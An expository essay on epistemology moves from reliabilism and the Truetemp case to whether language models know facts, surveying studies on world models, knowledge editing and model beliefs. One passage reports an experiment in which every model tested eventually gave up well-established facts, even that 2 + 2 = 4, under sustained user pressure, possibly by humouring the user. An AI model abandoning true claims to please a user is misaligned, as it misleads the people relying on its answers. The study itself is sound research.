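Goldman agrees that people like Truetemp seem to lack knowledge, but he doesn't think this refutes reliabilism. He suggests that people judge beliefs by comparing how they were formed with familiar good examples, such as seeing and remembering, and bad ones, such as wishful thinking. What makes these examples good or bad is their reliability. An implant that produces thoughts without any sensation doesn't resemble the good examples, so people judge it unfavorably even though it is reliable. Nagel objects that this explains why someone might hesitate to say Truetemp knows, but not why anyone would firmly deny it. Psychologists have found that people tend to credit others with knowledge too generously, especially when the others' beliefs are true.

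Nagel's own explanation of Truetemp's case has two stages. The device first makes him think of 104 degrees, and then he accepts the thought. When an odd thought comes to mind, people normally consider where it came from, but how well they can check it consciously depends on the information they have. Truetemp has no information to check the thought against and accepts it anyway, which is generally a bad way to form beliefs. If the device read 20 degrees too high, he would accept its readings just as readily. On Nagel's account, he has had a long run of true beliefs from an unreliable process, so a reliabilist can agree with Lehrer that he doesn't know the temperature.

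An internalist could change the story so that the device shuts down if it ever becomes inaccurate. Truetemp would then accept only accurate thoughts, and he still wouldn't know why. Nagel replies that this is no longer recognisable as acceptance, which works on what a person is conscious of. But we can describe what Truetemp does in at least two ways:

- He accepts whatever odd thought comes into his head. This is unreliable.
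- He accepts what an accurate device with a safety switch makes him think. This is reliable.

The Truetemp case raises the generality problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, which concerns situations closely linked to the one at issue, from global reliability, which concerns a type of process across all or many of its uses. Truetemp's acceptance may well be locally reliable but globally unreliable. Reliabilists can't use the case to defend their theory until they say which kind of reliability matters and why.

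James Beebe argues in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* (2004) that the Truetemp story leaves out too much. Real people who acquire a new way of perceiving usually go through a long and difficult adaptation. To give Truetemp settled, accurate beliefs about the temperature, a surgeon would have to build in the results of that learning as well as implant a device. Beebe finds that readers who realise this no longer think Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified.

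*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*, which defends Lehrer's verdict, also appeals to learning. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares knowing to an archer's hitting the target through skill, and archers become skilful by practising. Truetemp never practised detecting the temperature, so his accuracy isn't a skill. He also shows no curiosity about where his thoughts come from, though the paper doesn't blame him for this, since the surgery caused it. But a baby can feel that its bath is hot without practising, and a dog is never curious about the source of its beliefs. If the baby and the dog can still know things, it is unclear why a lack of practice or curiosity should stop Truetemp from knowing the temperature.

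Alvin Plantinga holds that knowledge requires a belief to come from faculties working as they were designed to. If brain damage happened to give someone reliably true beliefs, those beliefs would not be knowledge on this view. This condition is externalist, like reliability. It may not exclude Truetemp, though, since the surgeon designed the tempucomp to be accurate.

### How ordinary people judge the case

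Several research teams have asked people without philosophical training about Truetemp. In a version by Swain and colleagues (2008), a falling rock "rewires" the brain of a man named Charles so that he is always right about the temperature, though he doesn't know this. Participants rated the claim that Charles knows it is 71 degrees in his room from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 2.8 when they read this story first, 2.4 when they read it after a clear case of knowledge, and 3.2 when they read it after a clear case of someone who didn't know. Swain and colleagues concluded that such unstable reactions are poor evidence against reliabilism.

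This result has not held up well. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to repeat it, and three larger experiments followed. The first had 542 people in each group, and the other two had 185. The clear case of knowledge was usually a chemistry professor who had read in a leading journal that two disinfectants make a poisonous gas. The clear case of ignorance was Dave, who has a "special feeling" about the next coin toss and happens to be right.

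| What people read first | Charles and the rock: average rating | Charles and the rock: "Yes, he knows" | Lehrer's implant story: "Yes, he knows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 3.61 | 39% | 61% |
| A clear case of knowledge | 3.47 | 41% | 65% |
| Dave's lucky guess | 3.53 | 57% | 68% |

Only one difference in the table is large enough to suggest that the order of the stories matters. In the second experiment, 57 per cent of people who had just read about Dave said that Charles knew the temperature, compared with 39 per cent of those who read only about Charles. The experimenters lean towards treating this as a false positive, because no similar difference appeared in the other two experiments.

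More important for the dispute over reasons, 61 per cent of those who read only Lehrer's story, in nearly his own words, said the man knew the temperature. Lehrer thought it obvious that he didn't. But the figures don't show that most people side with the reliabilists. The story about the rock got an average above the middle of the five-point scale, but when people had to answer yes or no, most said no. Participants may also have been using the lightweight sense of "know" in which students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria if they can say so. An internalist can accept all these answers and say they concern the wrong kind of knowledge, but then she can't also claim that ordinary judgement plainly supports her.

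### The parrot that says "red"

Wilfrid Sellars had rejected the thermometer as a model of human knowledge well before Armstrong adopted it. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he considers a man, Jones, who looks at something green and says "This is green". One might think that this expresses knowledge because Jones has acquired a reliable tendency to say it when he looks at green things. Sellars, following H. H. Price, calls this the "thermometer view". He argues that a report must meet two conditions to express knowledge:

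1. The report has authority. Other people can infer from Jones's making it that something green is there.
2. Jones recognises this authority. He knows that his saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of something green in standard conditions.

A thermometer's reading meets the first condition but not the second. Sellars thinks this matters because calling a state knowledge does more than describe it. It places the state in what he calls "the logical space of reasons", which concerns whether people can justify their claims. If he is right, no law connecting a belief with a fact, however strict, could by itself make the belief knowledge.

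Sellars accepts that nobody can then know even one fact by observation without knowing many others, including general facts about which reports are reliable. This looks circular, because people seem to learn such general facts from particular observations. He replies that Jones must now remember past occasions when he said "This is green" and something green was there, but need not have known at the time that it was green. As a child, Jones was only picking up a verbal habit, but he can now cite those occasions as evidence.

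This explains how someone could gradually gain knowledge after starting with none, but it explains less well what justifies Jones now. His memories of green things support his belief that his reports are reliable, but he needs some reason to trust those memories. If his reason is that his memory has usually been right, he must rely on memory again to support that claim. Sellars would probably not be troubled by this, because he thinks knowledge has no fixed foundation. In his view, it is rational because people can question any part of it, though not all of it at once.

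Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, compares a person with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as the person, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as a reason to say "That's coloured", or as ruling out "That's green". It can't give reasons or ask for them, so on Brandom's view its words make no claim, and it therefore has nothing to know.

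This objection differs from the one about Truetemp. The parrot doesn't understand what it says, whereas Truetemp understands that it is 104 degrees and can infer that it is warmer than yesterday and too hot for a coat. But he has no reason for his belief about the temperature. One can require a knower to be able to use her belief as a reason for other things without requiring her to have a reason for the belief itself.

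Brandom describes an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery fragments by looking at them, but who can't say how and doesn't trust her first impressions. Her colleagues have noticed that these impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thinks they can say that she knows a fragment is Toltec before she has tested it. She couldn't justify the claim herself, but they can, because they know her impressions are reliable. So Brandom makes a concession to reliabilism that Sellars's second condition doesn't allow, though he still denies that the parrot is a knower.

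### Animals, children and another regress

If knowing requires the kind of reason Sellars demands, a two-year-old who runs to the window when her father's car pulls up doesn't know he is home, because she has no view about which of her beliefs are reliable. Some internalists accept this and say that we speak loosely when we say that small children and animals know things. Others require much less. Mattey mentions theories by John Pollock and Roderick Chisholm on which beliefs about the world can rest on how things appear, even if the believer has no opinion about whether appearances are trustworthy. The child has a conscious ground for her belief because she hears the car, while Truetemp has none because his thoughts arrive without any sensation.

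A sensation may not help Truetemp, though. Suppose the surgeon adds a faint tingle in his left ear that changes exactly with the temperature. Truetemp now has a conscious ground for his belief, but he doesn't know what the tingle means, and anyone who thought he lacked knowledge before will probably still think so. The tingle would help only if he realised that it indicates the temperature.

Michael Bergmann posed a dilemma for every theory that requires a believer to have access to the grounds for her belief. Such a theory either also requires her to recognise that those grounds support the belief, or it does not.

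- If she doesn't, access gives her no protection against the complaint about Norman, since her belief could be right by accident as far as she can tell.
- If she does, the recognition presumably has to be justified too. So she must have access to the ground for *that*, and recognise that it is a good one, and so on through ever more complicated beliefs.

An internalist may try to stop the regress by saying that the child just hears that her father is home and needs no view about the matter, whereas clairvoyance and implants need independent support. This fits most people's reactions quite well. But then access to reasons can't be what separates the child from Norman, because neither has any further reasons to offer. The difference may be that people have a long record of success with hearing, which is close to what a reliabilist would say.

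Reflection can still be useful despite the dilemma. A woman who suspects that she misheard can ask the speaker to repeat himself. A reliabilist can also accept that reflection matters, as Nagel does. When people form a belief by consciously weighing evidence, its reliability depends on the evidence they are conscious of. In those cases they need access to their reasons, but only because they would make more mistakes without it.

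### Two grades of knowledge

Sosa proposes to settle the dispute by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. Someone has animal knowledge if her belief is accurate because of her competence, as when she sees that it is raining. She has reflective knowledge if she also understands how she formed the belief and why that method is trustworthy. The child at the window has animal knowledge that her father is home. Her mother may have reflective knowledge, since she knows the sound of the car and knows that nobody else in the street has one like it.

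The distinction between animal and reflective knowledge lets both sides keep most of what they wanted. The reliabilist can say that Truetemp has animal knowledge of the temperature, and Lehrer can say that Truetemp lacks reflective knowledge of it. The regress is harmless because reflective knowledge can rest on animal knowledge about one's own faculties. Mattey goes further and calls the debate sterile. He thinks the two sides are analysing different things and keep arguing only because each claims the unqualified word "knowledge" for itself, when there is no such thing as unqualified knowledge.

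Distinguishing the two grades of knowledge removes some of the dispute. If one person says that Truetemp knows the temperature and another says that he doesn't, the distinction lets them see that they may agree about what is going on in his head, what he can explain, and how often he is right. But Sosa's animal knowledge still requires the believer's own competence, so the distinction doesn't help people who disagree about whether Truetemp's accuracy is a skill of his. They will also disagree about whether he has even animal knowledge.

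The division also leaves open why reflective knowledge should be the higher grade. If reflection is worth having because it prevents mistakes, it is one more means to reliability and adds nothing when it prevents none. Nagel cites Hilary Kornblith in support of the view that reliability is no better when it comes from conscious reasoning. An internalist has to find some further value in seeing one's reasons. One candidate is that a person who can give her reasons allows others to check them. If Truetemp rings to say that it is 104 degrees at his house, a friend who has never heard of the implant has no reason to believe him, and Truetemp can't supply one. The surgeon, who knows about the implant, would be right to trust him without asking for reasons. The friend lacks evidence of Truetemp's reliability, which someone else could provide.

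### A thermometer that talks

In a textbook puzzle, a reliable thermometer says the temperature aloud when prompted. A friend who is just as reliable, and who also has beliefs, would normally count as knowing the temperature. If the thermometer doesn't know it because thermometers have no beliefs, the puzzle is to explain what beliefs add.

Having beliefs doesn't connect the friend's answer more closely to the temperature. If anything it weakens the connection, since she, unlike the thermometer, could be talked out of a correct belief. This is a difficulty for Armstrong, because the relation that he says turns a belief into knowledge is one that a thermometer's reading also has. He therefore needs a separate reason for saying that only believers can know.

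The most promising reason is that the friend can use the answer. If she believes it is 3 degrees, she will put on a coat and expect the pond not to be frozen. If she then sees ice, she may doubt her belief. With the thermometer, someone else has to draw these conclusions from the reading. Dretske's point that a belief picks out one thing from all that a state indicates also fits here, because the friend can act on the fact that it is above freezing and ignore the exact figure.

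If this is what beliefs add, Brandom is right that knowing something involves being able to use it as a reason, at least in the simple way that a dog uses the sound of footsteps when it runs to the door. It doesn't follow that a knower must also have reasons to give for what it knows. On this view, the parrot and the talking thermometer don't know, while the dog does, and so does Truetemp if his accuracy isn't accidental. Those who accept information-based knowledge would say that the thermometer knows too, and that its lack of beliefs limits only what it can do with its knowledge.

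Another part of the puzzle is whether you have less evidence that the thermometer knows the temperature than that your friend does. You may have more evidence that the thermometer is right, since the manufacturer will have tested it and nobody has tested your friend. But you can find out whether your friend believes what she says by asking her whether the pond will be frozen. If a thermometer could also answer this and many similar questions, it would be much harder to deny that it knows the temperature.

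## Does a language model know that Paris is the capital of France?

A language model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Unlike a talking thermometer, it can also use its answer in other tasks, such as naming the river that runs through the city or planning a weekend there, so it seems to know the fact. The information-based definition of knowledge has the weakest requirements, but it is surprisingly hard to apply to a language model.

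### Which training histories are possible?

Unlike a thermometer's display, which changes when the room warms up, a model's weights stay the same after training ends, whatever happens in France. They carry information about France only because people would have written different things if France had been different, and training on those texts would have produced different weights. So we have to decide which combinations of facts, texts and training count as possible.

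Let w stand for the facts about the world, D for the training text, and r for whatever is random in training, such as the order of the passages. The weights W depend on the text and the random choices:

W = T(D, r)

A model with weights W then knows p if and only if p is true in every possible combination (w, D, r) for which T(D, r) = W. Since w doesn't appear in the equation, the weights depend on the world only through the text. The result varies greatly with the combinations we allow:

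- Paris is the capital in all of them. Then every model knows that it is, even one whose weights are random numbers, and so does a stone.
- The capital varies, and the texts always name the right city. Then a model that has learned to answer "Paris" knows that Paris is the capital.
- The capital varies, and the texts may be the same whatever it is, perhaps because every publisher has joined in a hoax. Then no model knows what the capital is.

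The most sensible approach to this fact is to suppose that France had a different capital and assume that the texts would name that city instead. Dretske made a similar assumption when he treated a gauge's working wiring as part of a fixed channel. But texts reflect some facts more reliably than others, so we can't assume this for everything a model says.

We also have to decide how finely to describe the model's state. Changing one passage in the training text usually shifts many weights slightly, so the exact weights carry information about tiny details of the text, such as a spelling mistake in one forum post, even if those details never affect the model's output. Williamson's observer of the unmarked clock had the same problem, since her exact state carried exact information that she couldn't use. We can avoid this by using a coarser description that records only that the model answers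 "Paris" however someone words the question, much as we recorded the thermometer's display and not the position of every molecule in it.

### Three facts

Every source reports the capital of France correctly. If Lyon had been the capital, atlases, newspapers and school exercises would have said so, and the model would have answered "Lyon". The model therefore answers "Paris" only if Paris is the capital, so it knows that Paris is the capital. *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (Broersen, 2025) also says that if the facts had been different, what the models say would have been different too.

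Broersen's condition is weaker than the information-based definition, which allows no exceptions. Suppose someone could flood the web with false passages, so that a model would answer "Paris" even if the capital were Lyon. Nobody has done this, and nobody would have done it if Lyon had been the capital, so his condition still holds. But if we count the flood as possible, the model no longer has knowledge under the information-based definition, just as the thermometer didn't when its display might have stuck.

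*The sources repeat an error.* Suppose a hundred websites say that a village church dates from 1412, all copying a guidebook whose author misread 1472. A model trained on these sites answers "1412", which it can't know because it's false. It doesn't know that the date is 1472 either, if the author could have misread 1442 the same way. The hundred copies carry no more information about the church than the guidebook does, but they make the model much more confident than a single mention would.

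Suppose the author had guessed 1412 and happened to be right. The model would pass any test that counts correct answers, but it still wouldn't know the date, because the guidebook and its copies would have been the same if the church had dated from 1450. A reliabilist might disagree, depending on whether the relevant process is learning dates from websites or from this guidebook.

*The fact changed after training.* Suppose a model's training ended in June, when a woman was prime minister, and she resigned in September. In October the model still names her and is wrong. In August she is still in office and the model names her correctly, but its weights would have been the same if she had resigned in July. So even in August the model doesn't know that she is prime minister. At most it knows that she was when people wrote the latest texts in its training data.

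The same goes for Paris if France could have moved its capital since training ended. This isn't absurd, since Brazil moved its capital from Rio de Janeiro to Brasília in 1960. Few people would take the possibility seriously over six months, but they might over fifty years. A web search can restore the knowledge because it adds new text to the prompt and changes the model's activations, which are also part of its local state. This works only if we can ignore situations in which the search returns the same text and the text is wrong.

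None of these verdicts requires any kind of access. A model that answered "Lyon" exactly when Paris was the capital would carry the same information as one that answered correctly. Once we fix the possibilities, second-order knowledge follows, as it did for the thermometer. For example, in August the model knows that it doesn't know who is prime minister, even while it names her without expressing doubt.

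### Paul's instrumental knowledge

In January 2026, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that language models have *instrumental knowledge*, which doesn't require consciousness. For a system to have such knowledge, the proposition must be true, the system must have an instrumental belief in it, and the system must succeed reliably. An instrumental belief is, roughly, a state that functions as a belief in some task, such as finding the right next word.

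A model that correctly completes sentences about the French capital, however they are worded, seems to meet all three conditions. Reliable success requires access in the sense that the model must be able to use the fact. For a chatbot, using a fact often means reporting it, but the conditions don't require second-order knowledge or privileged access. They also leave open which possibilities count, since "reliably" has to cover some range of situations. The model that names the prime minister in August is reliable over the summer but not over a decade.

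Paul had proposed instrumental knowledge in a 2024 article with Ilker Yildirim, and Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied briefly in *LLMs don't know anything*. They object, among other things, that the proposal treats language models as agents when they are only models. A map of France also helps people get to Paris, and nobody thinks the map knows the way. But a map doesn't complete any task by itself, whereas a language model produces the answer. That may not be enough to make the model an agent, but Paul's three conditions don't obviously require it to be one.

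Her account also assumes that language models lack world models, and researchers can test this assumption. A world model is an internal representation of the state of some domain, which a system can use to work out what would happen if that state changed.

Some of the best evidence against this premise comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), its activations encode the full board with over 99 per cent accuracy. A probe could find this encoding even if the network never used it, but *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) notes that researchers could also control the network's outputs by altering the represented board. Others have found similar representations in networks trained on chess. The activations of Llama-2, a general language model, encode where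 places are and when things happened.

Other networks predict well without a good world model. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) describes one that learned to navigate a city and predicted routes almost perfectly, although its internal map was spatially incoherent. Models trained on the paths of planets failed to recover Newton's mechanics. The paper's own result, however, is that fairly small language models keep track of the changing states of things in ordinary stories better than people do. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) notes that models have failed at causal reasoning over several steps, and that their representations can be fragile when the structure of a problem changes.

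A model can also have a representation and fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) examined prompts that give familiar words new meanings by placing them in an unfamiliar structure. The models' activations came to reflect this structure, but the representations were "largely inert", and open-weight models struggled to use them in later tasks. The strongest models, which write out their reasoning first, sometimes succeeded. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that worked examples in the prompt can get models to use such representations.

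Paul's premise is therefore too broad, since some models do have world models of some domains. This doesn't weaken her case for instrumental knowledge, which doesn't require a world model, but it makes it harder to maintain that models have *only* instrumental knowledge. If a model represents where Paris lies and can work out what would follow if the government moved to Lyon, it has more than the ability to complete a sentence.

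### Tacit knowledge and the Eiffel Tower

A model could answer every question about the Eiffel Tower correctly by memorising each question with its answer. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that some models have more than memorised answers and possess tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990.

Tacit knowledge lies between two extremes. A program has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France". A network merely *conforms* to a rule if its outputs happen to fit it. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform both to a rule about the shape of their ears and to a rule about their pupils, and its answers may not show which rule it relies on, if either. For tacit knowledge, something inside the system must correspond to the rule and produce the behaviour,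 though nobody need be able to read the rule off. Davies sets three constraints:

1. *Semantic description.* The system's inputs and outputs must represent something. A model's inputs and outputs are words, so this is easy to meet.
2. *Causal systematicity.* When several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism must account for all of them. One mechanism would have to lie behind every answer that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris.
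3. *Syntactic structure.* Inputs that are alike in meaning must share an internal property that engages this mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks of the usual kind fail the constraint on syntactic structure. The word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns of activation in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no property that both patterns share. Budding relaxes the constraint. A language model assigns similar lists of numbers to words and phrases with similar meanings, and she argues that this is enough for the same mechanism to process them. The constraint was meant to secure causal systematicity, which researchers can test for directly, so relaxing it need not be special pleading for language models.

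Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them bit by bit to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain parts of the middle layers. They then altered the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to other wordings and mostly left unrelated facts alone. After a similar edit moved the tower to Berlin, the model produced text saying that people walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had memorised each answer separately, changing one should have left the others unchanged.

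The edits didn't always carry over, however, and they sometimes affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other layers worked about as well as edits in the layers where the first method had located the fact. So a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact, and the mechanism may extend over several layers. Budding calls the evidence preliminary for such reasons, but it suggests that the model uses a common mechanism to answer different questions about the tower.

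A bigger problem with calling this knowledge is that, after the edit, the model meets the three constraints just as well for the falsehood that the tower is in Rome. The constraints describe how a system holds a piece of information and don't require it to be true. Adding that requirement wouldn't be enough either. If an engineer correctly guessed the date of the village church and edited it into a model, the model's answer would be true and well organised, but still right only by luck. Budding acknowledges the controversy over the word "knowledge" and sets it aside, because she is interested in what explains a model's behaviour.

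Tacit knowledge requires access only in the narrow sense that the mechanism must actually be used to produce the answers. The knower doesn't have to be able to report the knowledge or be aware of it. English speakers, for example, follow many grammatical rules that they couldn't state, and they often don't know they are following them.

### Does what a chatbot says guide what it does?

E.P. could find his bathroom but couldn't say where it was. Broersen thinks chatbots have the opposite problem, because they can state facts that don't guide their behaviour. He is willing to say they have knowledge in the pragmatic sense that a book does. On his view, what a chatbot says about the world indicates what it knows, even if it doesn't use that knowledge.

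Broersen's main example is chess. A chatbot can recite all the rules, including ones that many amateurs have never heard of. It also plays fairly well, until it makes an illegal move. Or it may explain that a certain opening works well against a famous player, but if its opponent then claims to be that player, it may not choose that opening. Broersen argues that the model learned to state the rules from books about chess and learned to play from records of games, and that nothing connects the two.

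Broersen supports this with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but record games played by the correct rules. The model would learn to recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and nothing in its training would lead it to detect the conflict. He concludes that a chatbot's statements are never the basis of its behaviour, and that more training on consistent texts would hide this disconnect without removing it.

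The thought experiment shows that training *could* produce a model whose statements don't match its behaviour, but not that the two are unconnected in every model. A child might learn a false rule of grammar at school and go on speaking as before, but other things she learns there could still affect what she does. Broersen replies to a similar comparison that a person who is shown a conflict between what she says and what she does will give reasons or excuses, then usually change her mind or her behaviour. A chatbot, by contrast, apologises and often makes the same mistake again.

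Some evidence also contradicts the strong claim that statements never guide behaviour. When Meng and colleagues edited a model to relocate the Eiffel Tower, the model changed both the city it named and the sights it described along the way. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests the influence of a model's own writing more directly. Two models each reasoned in writing about an uncertain question several times, and were asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given question came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so what a model has just written can influence what it does next.

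If Broersen answered that the earlier text affects the later text only as a pattern of words, and not through its content, he would have to say what the model would do differently if the content did guide it. We would expect a disconnected chatbot to say that Paris is the capital of France, but then plan a journey to Lyon when someone asks for a train to the French capital. If a model consistently avoids such mistakes, there is little reason to deny that it uses the fact, even if it sometimes breaks the rules of chess.

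### A platypus and a survey

The usual test counts one correct completion as knowledge. Fierro and colleagues compare it with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and work out what a language model would have to do to meet each one. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists how much they agreed with a short statement of each definition.

| Knowledge is … | What a model must do to know p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
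|---|---|---|---|
| True, coherent belief | Be confident of p and of everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that implies p is false | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Be confident of p, with some rationale for it available | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that has no analysis | Have p in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
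| True belief from intellectual virtue | Be confident of p only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps with correct predictions | Probably be confident of p and of its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Coherent belief requires a model to believe every logical consequence of what it believes. A model that knows Paris is the capital of France must therefore reject the claim that Lyon is. A model whose answer changes with the wording does not meet this condition, because two wordings of a fact follow from each other. The condition is so demanding that no human being meets it.

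Fierro and colleagues applied the definitions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. These answers are inconsistent, so the model doesn't know the fact under the definition that requires coherent belief. It does know it under the definition that requires justification, because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation, and under the predictive definition, because the rule that mammals don't lay eggs is usually right.

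This is a harsh test of coherence. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say no if asked whether mammals lay eggs, because they would take the question to be about mammals in general. A better test would ask whether *all* mammals give birth to live young.

The definition in terms of justification doesn't require a model to see its own reasons, though internalists do, because researchers could supply the justification by tracing an answer back to passages in the training text. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2025) distinguishes reliably transmitting truths from having reflective knowledge, much as Sosa does. A model that passes on what is in the atlases may only be transmitting truths. Intellectual virtue doesn't require access to reasons either, though it is hard to see how anyone would establish that a model's confidence comes only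 from aiming at the truth.

Fierro and colleagues judge a model's confidence from its answers, so most of their tests rely on what the model reports. Their formal appendix requires more, because it builds on the logic S4, which includes the KK principle. But they never test for second-order knowledge, and the platypus example doesn't depend on the principle.

The survey had 105 respondents, whom the researchers found through mailing lists and personal contacts. Half identified as philosophers and 36 per cent as computer scientists. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11 per cent of the philosophers said yes and 54 per cent said no. Of the computer scientists, 34 per cent said yes and 31 per cent said no. Both groups were more favourable when asked whether models *could* have knowledge in theory. Of the philosophers, 24 per cent said yes and 33 per cent said no, and of the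 computer scientists, 55 per cent said yes and 21 per cent said no.

The survey included only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so a difference of a few percentage points amounts to one or two people. It also predates today's models. The gap between the two groups is still large enough to take seriously, and it doesn't come from a general belief that only humans can know things, since just 22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer scientists held that view.

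The answers about definitions are harder to interpret. The statement about true belief left out the coherence requirement, so many who accepted it may not accept the full definition. The "knowledge bank", which Fierro and colleagues base on Williamson's work, also represents his view poorly. He holds that knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus further conditions, which doesn't imply that a knower keeps its knowledge in a store.

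### Do language models have beliefs?

Four of the five definitions require belief, so anyone who denies that models believe things can quickly argue that models know nothing. Broersen denies it because he thinks believing involves a mental act of committing oneself to a claim while uncertain about it, and he sees neither the commitment nor the uncertainty in a language model. This is a strong requirement, because most people read as children that Paris is the capital of France and have relied on it since, without ever committing themselves to it while in doubt.

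*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls people who ascribe minds to language models *inflationists* and those who resist this *deflationists*. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a broad form of inflationism that ascribes beliefs to models but leaves open whether they are conscious.

On the deflationist side, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have genuine intentionality, the capacity of a mental state to be about something. It considers Grindrod's argument, based on Ruth Millikan's theory of language, that a model's word "Paris" is about the city because the model produces it by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper replies that the word may be about Paris even if the model doesn't *intend* anything by it. This is a fair criticism of inferring a mind from meaningful words, but it isn't evidence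 that the model lacks beliefs.

Interpretationists hold instead that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. McCarthy's defence of the thermostat was similar. Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into a test with three tasks. In one, a model reads the record of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. The model answers sixteen separate prompts, including how likely a certain player is to be the werewolf, whether to vote that player out, and whether to accept a bet at stated odds. The other two tasks concern screening for kidney disease and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each of the three tasks has 500 cases.

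If the model has a degree of belief, a single number for each case should be enough to predict its answers, and for the most capable models it was. Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. Their predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often changed when the same choice was presented as a bet.

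This is good evidence that capable models have beliefs if interpretationists are right about what beliefs are, which Smolin and Wilder leave open. Their tasks also involve uncertain judgements, where degrees of belief can vary, rather than settled facts like the capital of France. Such beliefs involve more access than a thermometer has, because the model's reports have to fit its behaviour. The test doesn't look for second-order knowledge or consciousness.

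Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five well-established facts, including that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Each model first rejected the false claim that Barcelona is the capital. The researchers then pressed it over twenty turns without offering any evidence about Spain. For example, they told the model that it was their friend and that friends must trust each other, or argued that its convictions were only statistics about its training data.

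Every model backed down at some point, even on whether 2 + 2 = 4. The newer ones mostly resisted appeals to friendship but could still be swayed by arguments about whether they could know anything. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models don't hold these facts as core beliefs, meaning commitments so central that a believer keeps them even when she can't answer an argument against them.

The criterion was strict, however. A model failed if it gave way even once in five attempts, and suspending judgement counted as giving way. Some of the models may have been humouring the user, although the prompts discouraged this and the experimenters excluded answers that were openly hypothetical. They also didn't test people with the same conversation. Most importantly, a belief needn't be unshakeable to be knowledge. Questioning can make someone doubt what she knew a moment earlier, as in Das and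 Salow's World Cup example.

Such a conversation changes the model's activations but not its weights. When the experimenters started a new conversation, the same model again said that Madrid was the capital. So if the weights carried that information at the start, they still carried it when the model agreed that the capital was Barcelona. It is more natural to ascribe the belief, if there was one, to the model in a particular conversation, where it can come and go. Smolin and Wilder's results also support distinguishing the information in the weights from the belief in a conversation. A model's answers after one piece of reasoning helped them predict its answers after another, but they could generally predict an answer better from others that followed the same reasoning.

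## Can a system know what it cannot work out or say?

Suppose a computer's register holds the number 8,051. This number equals 83 × 97 in every possible situation, so whenever the register holds 8,051, it holds the product of 83 and 97. On the information-based definition, the computer therefore knows the number's prime factors, even if it has no program for finding them. It would also know the prime factors of a thousand-digit number in its register, although finding them might take longer than anyone could wait.

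Under the information-based definition of knowledge, a system knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. Logicians call this logical omniscience. It matters little when an engineer is describing a thermometer, which never has to work anything out. But the definition also implies that a computer that knows a number knows its prime factors, even though the computer can't use them to decipher a message until it has found them. If knowledge is supposed to explain what a system does, the definition ascribes far too much of it.

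### What a system's own procedure returns

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, keep the information-based definition and add a second kind of knowledge beside it. They split a component's local state into an algorithm A and some data d. When someone asks whether the component knows p, A runs on p and d and gives one of three outputs:

- "Yes": the component knows p.
- "No": the component does not know p. This doesn't mean that p is false.
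- "?": the algorithm could not work out whether the component knows p.

The component has *algorithmic* or *explicit* knowledge of p, written Xp, if the output is "Yes":

Xp if and only if A(p, d) = "Yes"

Suppose the computer with the register tries dividing by each prime below 1,000. If someone asks whether 8,051 has a factor between 80 and 90, it finds that 83 divides 8,051 and outputs "Yes". If someone asks whether a certain thousand-digit number is prime, it may find no factor below 1,000 and output "?". In the information-based sense, it already knew the answer to both questions.

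The algorithm has to be part of the component's state, because a suitable algorithm always exists. For any p, either a program that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No" gives the right answer. A component that could run both still wouldn't know p unless it knew which to use.

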